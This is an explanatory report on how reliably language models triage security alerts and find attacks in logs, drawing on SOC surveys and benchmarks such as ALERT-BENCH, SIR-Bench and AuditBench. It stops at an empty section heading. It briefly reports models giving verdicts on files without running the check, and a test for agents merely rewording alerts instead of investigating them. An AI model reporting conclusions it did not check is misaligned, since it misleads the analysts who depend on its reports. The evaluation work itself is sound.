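# The reliability of language models in investigating and attributing security incidents

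## What does an incident investigation involve, and what counts as an error?

A security incident is an event that harms or threatens an organisation's computers or data without lawful authority, such as an intruder entering the network or a thief using an employee's password. Large organisations usually watch for incidents through a security operations center (SOC), a team that receives automatic warnings, decides which ones matter and responds to them. Since late 2022, these teams have been trying out language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that reply to text with text. The models now judge warnings, search logs (records of computer activity), help to reconstruct break-ins and suggest who was responsible. They make mistakes in all these tasks, as human analysts do. How often they make them depends heavily on the task and on what counts as a mistake.

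### A break-in from first alert to final report

At a hypothetical furniture wholesaler with 600 staff, protective software on a payroll clerk's laptop raises an alert at 10:14 on Monday, an automatic warning that some activity matched a detection rule. The spreadsheet program has started PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, and PowerShell has fetched a file from an unfamiliar address. Many cases begin this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners by the training company SANS, found that 86% of teams respond to alerts from laptops and servers, and 77% to reports from users.

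The first step is triage. An analyst, usually a junior one, decides whether the activity could be an attack, then closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual ranks: Tier 1 does triage, Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes up, Tier 3 takes major incidents and hunts for intruders nobody has noticed, and Tier 4 manages the centre. The wholesaler's Tier 1 analyst has to rule out innocent explanations. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives a standard example: the supposed intruder may be an administrator using remote tools to update software. The analyst rings the IT department, finds nobody who ran the command, and escalates the case to Tier 2.

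To find out how far the intruder has got, the Tier 2 analyst searches the SIEM, the store in which the company collects its security logs. A search for every machine that contacted the same address turns up two more laptops, and a search for the clerk's account turns up a login to the main file server at 02:10 on Saturday. At this point the wholesaler declares an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an incident from an event, which is anything observable that happens on a computer system. A login at two in the morning is an event, and it becomes part of an incident if the person logging in stole the password. The log entry may look the same whether or not the password was stolen.

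Logs hold only what someone set the machines to record, so a forensic specialist examines the laptop itself to find out what the intruder did there. Digital forensics means recovering and interpreting evidence from disks, memory, network traffic and logs. Many companies hire such a specialist only when they need one, and Crowley lists forensics among the work that SOCs most often outsource. The specialist copies the laptop's memory and disk before anyone changes them, then finds a scheduled task that restarts the intruder's program every morning and traces of a tool that reads stored passwords. One of the passwords belongs to an administrator. A SIEM search for the administrator's account then turns up a fifth machine, the backup server, which the first searches had not covered.

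The lead investigator uses these pieces to build a timeline, which must explain how the intruder got in and what happened in what order. The clerk opened an attachment on Thursday at 16:20. The intruder stole the password on Friday, logged in to the file server early on Saturday, and at 02:40 sent four gigabytes to an outside address. The intruder's return triggered Monday's alert, almost four days after the break-in. CISA lists the questions an investigation should settle by this stage, including how the intruder first gained access, which accounts the intruder controls, what would let the intruder back in after a clean-up, and whether data left the network.

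Containment means cutting the intruder off, and the hard part is choosing what to isolate and when. The incident handlers isolate the three laptops at once. Isolating the file server is a harder decision because the warehouse takes its orders from it, and NIST gives shutting down critical services as an example of a decision that may belong to the organisation's leadership. CISA warns that an intruder who notices the response may switch methods, but waiting to learn the full scope leaves the intruder free to carry on. The team goes back to the logs whenever it finds a new sign of compromise, so the stages overlap and repeat.

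Attribution means judging which person, group or state carried out the attack. Threat-intelligence analysts, often at an outside firm, usually do this, though police or government agencies may hold evidence that the victim lacks. The analysts compare the intruder's methods with those of known groups, using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from the non-profit MITRE, as a common vocabulary. Internet addresses are of limited help because, as CISA points out, attackers often change them between campaigns. The wholesaler may never learn more than that the attackers were probably criminals after money. In its final report, the team explains to managers and lawyers what happened, why it was possible (a setting let spreadsheets from outside run commands) and what the company should change.

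### Where models come in

The simplest arrangement is a chat assistant. The Tier 1 analyst pastes in the PowerShell command and asks what it does. The analyst chose the evidence and still has it on the screen, so they can check the answer against it. In a second arrangement, the model is built into the security product, which displays a written summary above the alert before the analyst asks for anything. The analyst may not know which records the summary is based on.

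A language model can also work as an agent, running searches and tools in several steps. Given the clerk's alert, the agent runs the SIEM searches that the Tier 2 analyst would have run and proposes a verdict with its reasons, which a person accepts or rejects. Some teams let the agent close alerts itself. If such an agent mistakes the activity behind the clerk's alert for a software update, it closes the case by 10:15 and nobody at the wholesaler reads the alert.

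Practitioners' accounts suggest that they usually use language models cautiously. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use, 139 concerned triage and incident response. Most often the model helped a person investigate. Less often, it assessed alerts first and a person approved its verdicts. Only five posts described handing whole classes of work to a model, including one about a security chief whose system isolated machines and disabled accounts by itself. Posts from people already using the tools were more often about writing scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%) than about triage and response (18%). Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and the posts predate the current generation of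 agents.

Surveys give higher and less consistent figures. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. The question covered older machine-learning tools as well as language models, and SANS (2026) counts 81 of the 444 respondents as working in the cybersecurity industry, the largest group. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which covers a second SANS survey, reports that 56% of teams use generative AI to analyse logs, and puts AI use at 47% for incident investigation and 35% for forensic investigation. Vendors' surveys give lower figures. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) found that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are piloting or evaluating it. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security company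 Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since an analyst who sometimes asks ChatGPT about a command counts as an AI user in one survey and not in another.

Kohgadai gives the most detailed breakdown of autonomy. Among the teams using AI, 13% use it only for reading and triage, 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it take low-risk actions itself, and 13% also let it take medium-risk actions. None gives it full autonomy without supervision. Bromiley, by contrast, found that 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous, but that question covered all security work and defined the term as "very little oversight". Kohgadai and Bromiley both work for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, so the two surveys are less independent than they look.

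### Misses, false alarms and the measures built on them

Errors are easiest to count at triage. A miss, or false negative, is a real attack judged harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity judged to be an attack. Suppose a tool judges 1,000 of the wholesaler's alerts, with these results:

| | Tool flags it | Tool closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
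| Harmless activity | 60 (false alarms) | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of alerts that come from real attacks, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool catches, 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, 40 of 100, or 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two figures, so a tool cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything. Some teams also track the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the tool flags, here 60 of 950, or about 6%. That sounds far better than a precision of 40%, although both figures reflect the same 60 false alarms, because a low base rate means that harmless alerts far outnumber real attacks.

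A base rate of 5% is realistic for some kinds of alert. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) classifies 5.8% of AI-related alerts as genuine security risks and 94.1% as noise. A genuine risk is not always an attack, so the share of real attacks was probably lower.

A false alarm at triage takes up an analyst's time. Kohgadai's respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so the 60 false alarms in the table would take about 45 hours. A miss leaves the intruder free to continue. If the Tier 1 analyst had closed the clerk's alert, the intruder would have kept an administrator's password and a foothold on the backup server, and nothing would have prompted anyone to look again.

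False alarms do more harm later in the investigation. One during containment can stop the warehouse for a day, and a false attribution accuses the wrong people. False alarms also lead to misses. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. The F1 score doesn't reflect any of this because it gives precision and recall equal weight. NIST asks organisations to tune their monitoring until both kinds of error reach "acceptable levels", which will differ between a hospital and a furniture wholesaler.

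Precision and recall also apply to the later stages whenever the answer is a list. The intruder compromised five machines at the wholesaler. An agent that names six, four of them correctly, has a precision of 4 in 6 and a recall of 4 in 5, and the intruder may come back through the machine it missed. Other errors are harder to score this way, such as a timeline that puts real events in the wrong order or includes an event for which no record exists. Practitioners complain about such inventions. Of the 58 posts in which Nath and colleagues found an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative, and one poster described a model that made up evidence for a wrong conclusion.

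All of these measures need a right answer to compare against. We know the answer for the invented break-in because someone made it up. In a working SOC, the nearest substitute is often an experienced analyst's opinion. Among Kohgadai's AI users, 30% said that the tool's verdicts match such an analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 44% said 70 to 89%. This agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because an analyst and a model can miss the same attack.

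### The model, the analyst with a model, and the whole process

The 80% recall in the table is for the model alone, when tested on 1,000 alerts with known answers. This is the easiest of the relevant figures to measure, and it is easy to mistake for the others.

An analyst who reads the model's verdict before deciding will score differently from the model alone. The analyst may catch some of the model's ten misses, but may also dismiss real attacks that the model flagged or accept its wrong verdicts (automation bias). If the analyst catches four of the misses and dismisses two of the flagged attacks, the two together catch 42 of the 50. Researchers have to observe people using the tool to get this number, because it can't be calculated from the model's own score.

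The whole process includes the alerts that nobody opens. Suppose that before the wholesaler bought a model, its analysts had time to read 700 of the 1,000 alerts. Those 700 included 35 of the 50 attacks, and the analysts caught 32. Their recall on the alerts they read was 91%, higher than the model's 80%, but the company's recall was 32 of 50, or 64%. A model that reads every alert and flags 40 of the attacks could therefore leave the company better protected, even though it judges individual alerts less well than the analysts do. This works only if the staff can follow up the 100 cases it flags. If they get through half of them, the company may catch fewer attacks than before.

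Security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated, but estimates of the share vary widely. Kohgadai's respondents leave 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS research paper, puts the share at nearly half in many organisations. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports a survey of 1,450 professionals by Vectra AI, another security vendor, in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed, which may be a looser term than "uninvestigated". Prophet Security and Vectra both sell remedies for the problem they are measuring. Teams tend to skip the alerts that look least serious, so they probably skip a smaller share of real attacks than of alerts.

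Even this count leaves out attacks that set off no alert. The wholesaler's intruder worked from Thursday to Monday without triggering one, so no triage tool, however accurate, could have helped during those days. Of Kohgadai's respondents, 38% had searched for and found malicious activity that their detection tools had missed.

Few teams collect the data needed to tell these cases apart. Bromiley found that 45% of teams track the time and cost that AI saves them, 37% track precision, 25% recall and 17% the false-positive rate. Precision takes little extra work to measure because analysts open the flagged alerts anyway. To estimate recall, someone has to search the 900 alerts that the tool closed for missed attacks. Some teams do similar checks. Kohgadai found that 40% of AI users have senior analysts spot-check a sample of verdicts, and 57% require a person to review every verdict before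 an alert is closed.

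## How often do models judge a security alert correctly?

In published tests, language models wrongly closed between 3% and 70% of real attacks. The tests at the two ends of that range were run by different people, with different alerts and different evidence available to the model, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better.

In the simplest kind of test, the model receives an alert that someone has already prepared. For *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put alerts from several kinds of security product into one common format and trained language models to sort them into four levels of risk. Their system chose the right level 94.2% of the time. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a similar commercial approach, in which models read a detection and return a verdict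 of true or false positive with a confidence score.

A tool can have high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and still miss many attacks. Of the 1,000 alerts in the wholesaler's table, 950 were harmless, so a tool that closed every alert would be 95% accurate and catch no attacks. Choosing among four risk levels is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, but the 94.2% figure doesn't measure how many of the errors were serious attacks graded as low risk.

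### Replaying a recorded attack

In a working SOC, an alert arrives without most of its context, and somebody has to find the rest. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test built around that search. The team replayed four days of recorded company logs through Wazuh, a free SIEM, and its detection rules raised alerts as they would have at the time. The logs came from an existing research dataset in which the attack steps are labelled. The team matched each alert to these steps and kept the answers hidden from the models.

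Each trial starts with one alert. The model can look up related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an internet address or username through the logs, count alerts, look for unusual spikes, and check which machine is which. It must escalate or dismiss the alert and justify the choice. The alert questions in SIABENCH, another benchmark, are easier because they come with the relevant network recording.

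The sample holds 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Reconnaissance caused 220 of those, with 126 from directory enumeration, in which a program requests a series of guessed web addresses to find hidden pages, and 94 from a scan for known weaknesses in WordPress, a common website system. The harmless alerts were mostly successful email logins and routine network events.

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools for each. Each approach judged every alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations.

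| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next step | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
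| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the paper.)

Direct-Prompt, the plainest approach, did best, with an F1 score of 0.744 against 0.371 for Chain-of-Verification. Its published scores imply that it raised only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts. Its accuracy was therefore about 93%, close to the figure from Zhao and colleagues, even though it dismissed 91 attack alerts, about one in twelve of all the alerts it closed.

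More computing did not lead to better verdicts. Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per alert, and Direct-Prompt about 5,000. Newer models show a similar pattern on a related task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) had agents answer 31 questions about two break-ins at a fictional company by searching its logs. Claude Fable 5 made 309 tool calls across all its runs and earned 88.4% of the points, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 calls and earned 73.0%. The scores are probably too high, because the dataset has been public since 2017 and some models could answer many of the questions without searching.

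### Why the agents dismissed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the record of every investigation to see what preceded the wrong verdicts. The clearest pattern was that attack alerts were dismissed more often when searches returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other approaches behaved much like ReAct, and dismissal became more likely as more searches came back empty.

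An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. In an example from the paper's second set of logs, a scanner was requesting a long list of web addresses, and one request triggered an alert. AIDA, the redesigned system the paper proposes, searched for that exact web address. The scanner had requested it only once, so AIDA found only the original alert and closed the case. Searching for the scanner's IP address would presumably have found its other requests.

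The habit of dismissing alerts when searches find no records is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. The dismissal rate for harmless alerts changed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the searches found anything, so nearly all the resulting errors were on attack alerts.

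Empty searches can't explain every miss, though. In 391 of the five approaches' 602 misses, the agent had found at least some records and still dismissed the alert. Empty searches and misses may also occur together partly because an attack step that leaves few traces is harder both to search for and to recognise.

A related failure is giving a verdict without running the check. Elastic, which sells a SIEM with a built-in AI agent, tests models by planting a simulated intrusion in a live copy of its product and recording every tool call they make. It reports that models sometimes call a file "clean" or "malicious" without looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Elastic caps the score of such an answer at 6 out of 10, even if the verdict is correct.

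Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65 but caused it to miss few additional attacks. Chain-of-Verification went from catching 121 attack alerts to catching 67. A SOC could tolerate Self-Refine's extra false alarms far more easily than those misses, although both count equally as wrong verdicts. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new record since its first verdict, so it had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

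The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating one, although closing warrants a more thorough search because a closed alert may never get a second look. The number of tool calls before each kind of verdict differed by at most 25%. Four of the five approaches made fewer successful searches, meaning searches that returned something, before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

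Escalating every alert that at least one of the five approaches flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, raising recall to 88%, but it would also have produced 143 false alarms.

The most serious of several problems with these error rates is the mix of alerts. Two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this beforehand could have beaten all five approaches, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest. The agents never had to tell a scanner's bad request from a customer's mistyped address, which is a large part of the job at a company with a public website. Many analysts would also deliberately close an alert about routine scanning, because automated scanners probe public websites all day.

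The test also counts individual alerts, not attacks. An agent that dismisses 50 of the 126 alerts from a directory sweep and escalates the other 76 has still told the team about the sweep. All 225 alerts come from one campaign in one set of logs, which the researchers chose partly because it was small enough to run repeatedly. The two alerts from the intruder gaining administrator rights would probably worry an investigator most, but two cases are too few to draw conclusions from.

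The study compared the five approaches using only GPT-4.1, which was 18 months old when the study appeared in October 2026. The choice of model clearly matters, since five freely downloadable models running inside AIDA had F1 scores between 0.098 and 0.952 on a 300-alert subset. A current model might make the empty-search mistake less often or not at all, but these data can't show whether it would.

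### Amazon's agent on Amazon's test

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) report a much lower miss rate in *SIR-Bench*. They all work at Amazon Web Services, and they built both the agent and the test. They describe the agent's model only as a frontier model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the result or tie it to a particular release.

SIR-Bench is based on 129 incident patterns from the company's records, which the team replayed in prepared cloud accounts. To simulate stolen credentials, for example, a script uses leaked access keys, takes on roles in other accounts, lists the stored files and copies them out. A language model then wrote variations with different names, regions, times and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. The benchmark has 794 cases, 475 with a real attack and 319 with harmless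 activity that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's unusual but legitimate work or a partner company logging in from its own account.

Averaged over ten runs, the agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14 of 475. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases and escalated the other 85. Begimher and colleagues put experienced analysts at 85 to 90% on attacks and 70 to 80% on harmless alerts. Those figures come from operational data on analysts working under time pressure, who did not judge the 794 test cases, so the comparison is rough and doesn't establish that the agent beats a person on the same alert.

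The agent misjudged harmless alerts most often when it had the least evidence. It worked from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account, which doesn't record what programs do inside an individual machine. For alerts about malicious files, it dismissed only 47.8% of the harmless cases but still caught 96.3% of the attacks. It seems to have escalated alerts when it couldn't tell whether they were harmless. GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH usually dismissed such alerts, and this difference may explain much of the gap between a 3% and a 40% miss rate. The clerk's PowerShell alert at the furniture wholesaler has the same lack of evidence, and someone would have to look at the laptop to settle it.

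Begimher and colleagues also tested whether the agent had investigated or merely reworded the alert, which they call "alert parroting". Their engineers listed the facts that a good investigation should find in each case. A finding counted as new if it wasn't in the alert, was evidence in its own right, and required a search to discover. A program compared the agent's report with the engineers' list by overlap in wording, and it agreed with human markers 91.3% of the time. The agent found 5.67 new facts per case on average and 41.9% of those on the list for the real attacks. So it usually reached the right verdict with less than half of the expected evidence, which is enough for triage but would leave a lot for the Tier 2 analyst to find. *SecRespond* (2026), which tested 23 models on compromised cloud machines, similarly found that the models reliably identified the problems an alert had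 flagged but struggled to look further.

Some of the SIR-Bench figures are inconsistent. The paper breaks its results down into four types of attack, and the breakdown implies that the agent dismissed about 69% of harmless cases, not the reported 73.4%. It also implies that the agent found about 34% of the expected new facts, with no type above 41.9%. The 97.1% detection rate matches its breakdown. The differences are too small to change the general picture, but the more precise figures are somewhat suspect.

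### One real attack in a hundred alerts

Real attacks make up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench, a mix that Begimher and colleagues consider close to what a live system produces. Other sources suggest that real attacks are much rarer. The Hacker News, for example, classed 5.8% of AI-related alerts as genuine risks. This difference changes what the agent's results would mean in practice.

If the wholesaler runs the Amazon agent on 1,000 alerts and 10 of them come from real attacks, the agent catches about 9.7 of those at its detection rate of 97.1%. It also wrongly escalates 26.6% of the 990 harmless alerts, or about 263. The analysts then receive about 273 cases, and under 4% of them are real. The agent's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the test, and only the share of alerts that come from real attacks has changed.

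| Real attacks per 1,000 alerts | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 (the mix in SIR-Bench) | 581 | 107 | 84% |
| 50 | 49 | 253 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 263 | 3.6% |

The headline score of SIR-Bench does not reflect this. Begimher and colleagues combine the detection rate with the rate at which the agent dismisses harmless cases, and weight detection far more heavily. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the combined score of 0.942 would be the same in every row of the table, while precision would change.

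By the same calculation, human analysts would do no better than the agent. At the rates Begimher and colleagues give for them, about 3 to 4% of the alerts they escalated would be real. For half of the agent's escalations to be real at this base rate, it would have to dismiss 99% of harmless alerts.

The agent would still cut the team's work from 1,000 investigations to 273, or from 750 hours to about 205 at the 45 minutes per investigation that Kohgadai's respondents reported. The 727 alerts it closed would contain 0.3 real attacks on average. This is a good trade-off for a team that reads every escalation. But analysts who see about 27 false alarms for every real attack may start to skim and miss attacks that the agent caught.

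At its ALERT-BENCH rates, Direct-Prompt would make the opposite tradeoff. It would escalate six of the ten attacks and about one harmless alert, and close the alerts for the other four attacks. Analysts would see few false alarms, but nobody at the wholesaler would be investigating those four intrusions.

Results in practice could differ from both calculations. SIR-Bench uses harmless cases built to look suspicious, but many everyday alerts are obviously harmless, and an agent would probably dismiss a larger share of those. Real attacks may be more unusual than the replayed ones, which would lower the detection rate.

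### Results from late 2026

The closest published results for the newest Claude and GPT-6 models measure how well they investigate incidents, not how well they decide whether to close or escalate an alert. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced an open benchmark of security tasks, which the network company Cisco released in December 2026. According to *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), the benchmark covers 28 models and includes 325 graded questions about 37 simulated incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on those questions, with 76.6%. A model's accuracy at deciding whether an incident has occurred may be higher or lower than its score on these questions.

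*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 on triaging security alerts. Canale simulated a company of 200 people, with computer systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own, and ran 73 attacks against it over a day and a half. Detection software combined weak signals about the same person, machine or account into alerts, which caught 39 of the attacks. In November 2026, Canale gave Gemini 4 each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. The system closed an alert if the model called it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

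Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to 3.3. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts (36%) that showed it part of an attack. The detection software alone would have alerted analysts to 39 of the 73 attacks. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of those 39 (31%), so analysts would have seen alerts for 27. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older Google model, closed every alert for 17 of the 39.

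Gemini 4 closed over a third of the attack alerts in this test, even though more than half of all the alerts were real. Its answers cited only events in the material supplied, so invented evidence did not cause these errors. When Gemini 4 could search for itself, it missed slightly fewer attacks (9 instead of 12) but let through nearly three times as many false alarms.

The test was a single simulation run by one author, with Gemini 4 on its low-effort setting, and the model can give a different verdict on the same alert the next time. The results also depend heavily on the system around the model. In a later experiment, Canale gave Gemini 4 better-filtered alerts and had a fixed rule send the riskiest ones straight to the analysts. Across three simulated periods, 25 detected attacks then depended on the model's verdict, and it missed none. In three new periods, it missed 4 of 23.

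## How well do models find an attack in logs?

Triage is a yes-or-no decision about one alert. When the wholesaler's Tier 2 analyst takes over the case, they have to find which of millions of log entries record the intruder's activity.

A log lists events and when they happened. The most detailed kind is the audit log, which records what programs ask the operating system to do, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to another machine. Linux has a recorder called auditd, and on Windows investigators can use Microsoft's Process Monitor. An entry gives the action and the program that took it, but not the purpose. When the clerk's spreadsheet program launched PowerShell, the laptop's audit log would have had separate entries for the launch, the connection to the unfamiliar address and each file PowerShell opened, mixed in with everything else the laptop was doing at 10:14.

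An attack also leaves traces in different kinds of log. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends a website a request containing a command to print the server's list of user accounts. The website's log records the request and a code meaning the server replied normally. The audit log shows that the server ran the command, and the network recording shows the list going out in the reply. An analyst with only the website's log can see the attempt but can't tell whether it worked.

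The volume of logs is another obstacle. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), one attack staged on a Windows machine produced 1.78 million raw log lines in three minutes. The researchers found that about 1,000 raw lines fill 128,000 tokens, the most that many models accept at once. At that rate, a model would have to read those three minutes of logs in about 1,800 separate portions.

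### When the model receives the relevant lines

Anand and colleagues at the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley and Google published the AuditBench test in June 2026. It has 51 scenarios, 36 with an attack and 15 with only harmless activity. The team staged 25 scenarios and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of audit logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

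The model has four tasks. In triage, it decides whether the log lines contain an attack. In the persistence task, it looks for anything that would let an intruder back in, such as the scheduled task on the clerk's laptop. In the lateral movement task, it looks for connections that give the intruder control of another machine, and in the exfiltration task, it looks for data leaving the machine. The model has no search tool. The researchers cut each log down to a short period around the event, 20 seconds in most of the OpTC attacks, and gave it to the model in portions.

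They tested five models from 2025. The table adds together their results for the staged scenarios and the OpTC ones.

| Model | Triage | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 found, 15 false alarms | 2 of 24, 3 | 5 of 9, 3 | 7 of 7, 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10, 12 | 5 of 24, 12 | 7 of 9, 8 | 5 of 7, 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10, 134 | 11 of 24, 45 | 8 of 9, 42 | 7 of 7, 37 |
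| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10, 133 | 12 of 24, 41 | 7 of 9, 25 | 7 of 7, 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10, 24 | 5 of 24, 19 | 4 of 9, 18 | 3 of 7, 5 |

The perfect triage scores alone are weak evidence that a model can distinguish attacks from harmless activity. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any portion of that scenario's log, so a tool that flagged everything would also find all ten. Each harmless portion flagged counted as a separate false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to flagging everything, with false alarms on 134 of the 166 harmless portions (81%). GPT-5 did much better, finding all ten attacks with only 15 false alarms (9%).

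For the other three tasks, Anand and colleagues give the false-positive rate as a share of all log lines, and on the logs behind the table it never exceeds 0.1%. That rate is nearly useless to a security team because it doesn't show what share of a model's reports are wrong. On lateral movement, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 11 real connections and raised 45 false alarms, so four out of five of its reports were wrong. GPT-5 raised three false alarms but missed 22 of the 24 connections. No model did well on this task, although the input always included the relevant lines.

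Anand and colleagues read the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, to see why the models flagged harmless activity. In 18 of them, the models' reasons relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the "most damning evidence" of an intrusion. A name is weak evidence either way, because an intruder can call a program anything. Four of the 19 involved activity that some teams would want to know about, such as switching off the system's integrity checks, so the models may have been right to flag it. Wide agreement was rare, and 350 false alarms came from only one or two models.

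### Log format, prompt wording and model size

The models scored in the table read a compact version of the logs. The OpTC logs were already in this form. For the staged scenarios, a program called SPADE converted each log into a list of statements, each describing one program's action on one file, program or connection, and removed much of the repetition. This cut the 1.78 million lines to 3,189. The new lines are longer than the raw ones, but a model can read them in eight portions instead of 1,800.

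The compact format did not help every model. Anand and colleagues compared the two formats only on Linux scenarios because the raw Windows logs were too big to test. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact version on all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with the raw lines on all four, and its F1 score for persistence rose from 0.47 with the compact version to 1.00. On triage, GPT-5 mini scored 0 with the compact version and 1.00 with the raw one. These differences are large partly because the comparison includes so few attacks: three for triage, one for lateral movement, five for persistence and four for exfiltration. The results are a good reason for a team to try both formats with its own model, but only weak evidence about which format is better.

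Rewording the prompt made a bigger and more consistent difference. The researchers compared a plain set of instructions with a second version that described attackers' actions more precisely, listed common harmless activity to ignore, and asked the model to reason in steps before giving a verdict. On exfiltration, the second prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 0.12 to 0.62 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.04 to 0.40, mostly by cutting false alarms. On triage, it helped Llama but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.22 to 0.13. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers improved the prompts by studying false alarms from the same staged scenarios they used to score the models.

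Smaller, cheaper models often did as well as larger ones. On the staged scenarios in compact form, the best of the three smaller models beat the best of the two larger ones at triage (F1 of 1.00 against 0.77), lateral movement (0.62 against 0.45) and persistence (0.80 against 0.57), but lost at exfiltration (0.56 against 0.77). On the OpTC scenarios, the two groups tied at triage and exfiltration. On the raw logs, the larger models did better on three of the four tasks. The smaller group had an extra chance at the best score because it had three models rather than two, and finding one more attack could have reversed some of these results. Still, there is little evidence here that paying for a larger model reliably improves log analysis.

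When a model did find an attack, its explanation was usually sound. Anand and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each explanation with a description of the staged attack and score it from 1 to 5. Scores averaged 3.79 for triage, 4.42 for persistence, 4.64 for lateral movement and 4.23 for exfiltration. Two of the researchers scored 30 of the explanations by hand, and Gemini's scores were within one point of their agreed scores 93% of the time. When an attack is real, a good explanation is a reasonable sign that the model understood it. An analyst can't use the explanation to judge whether the attack is real, because the models also wrote fluent explanations for the harmless "clear_logs" task.

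### When the model has to query a database

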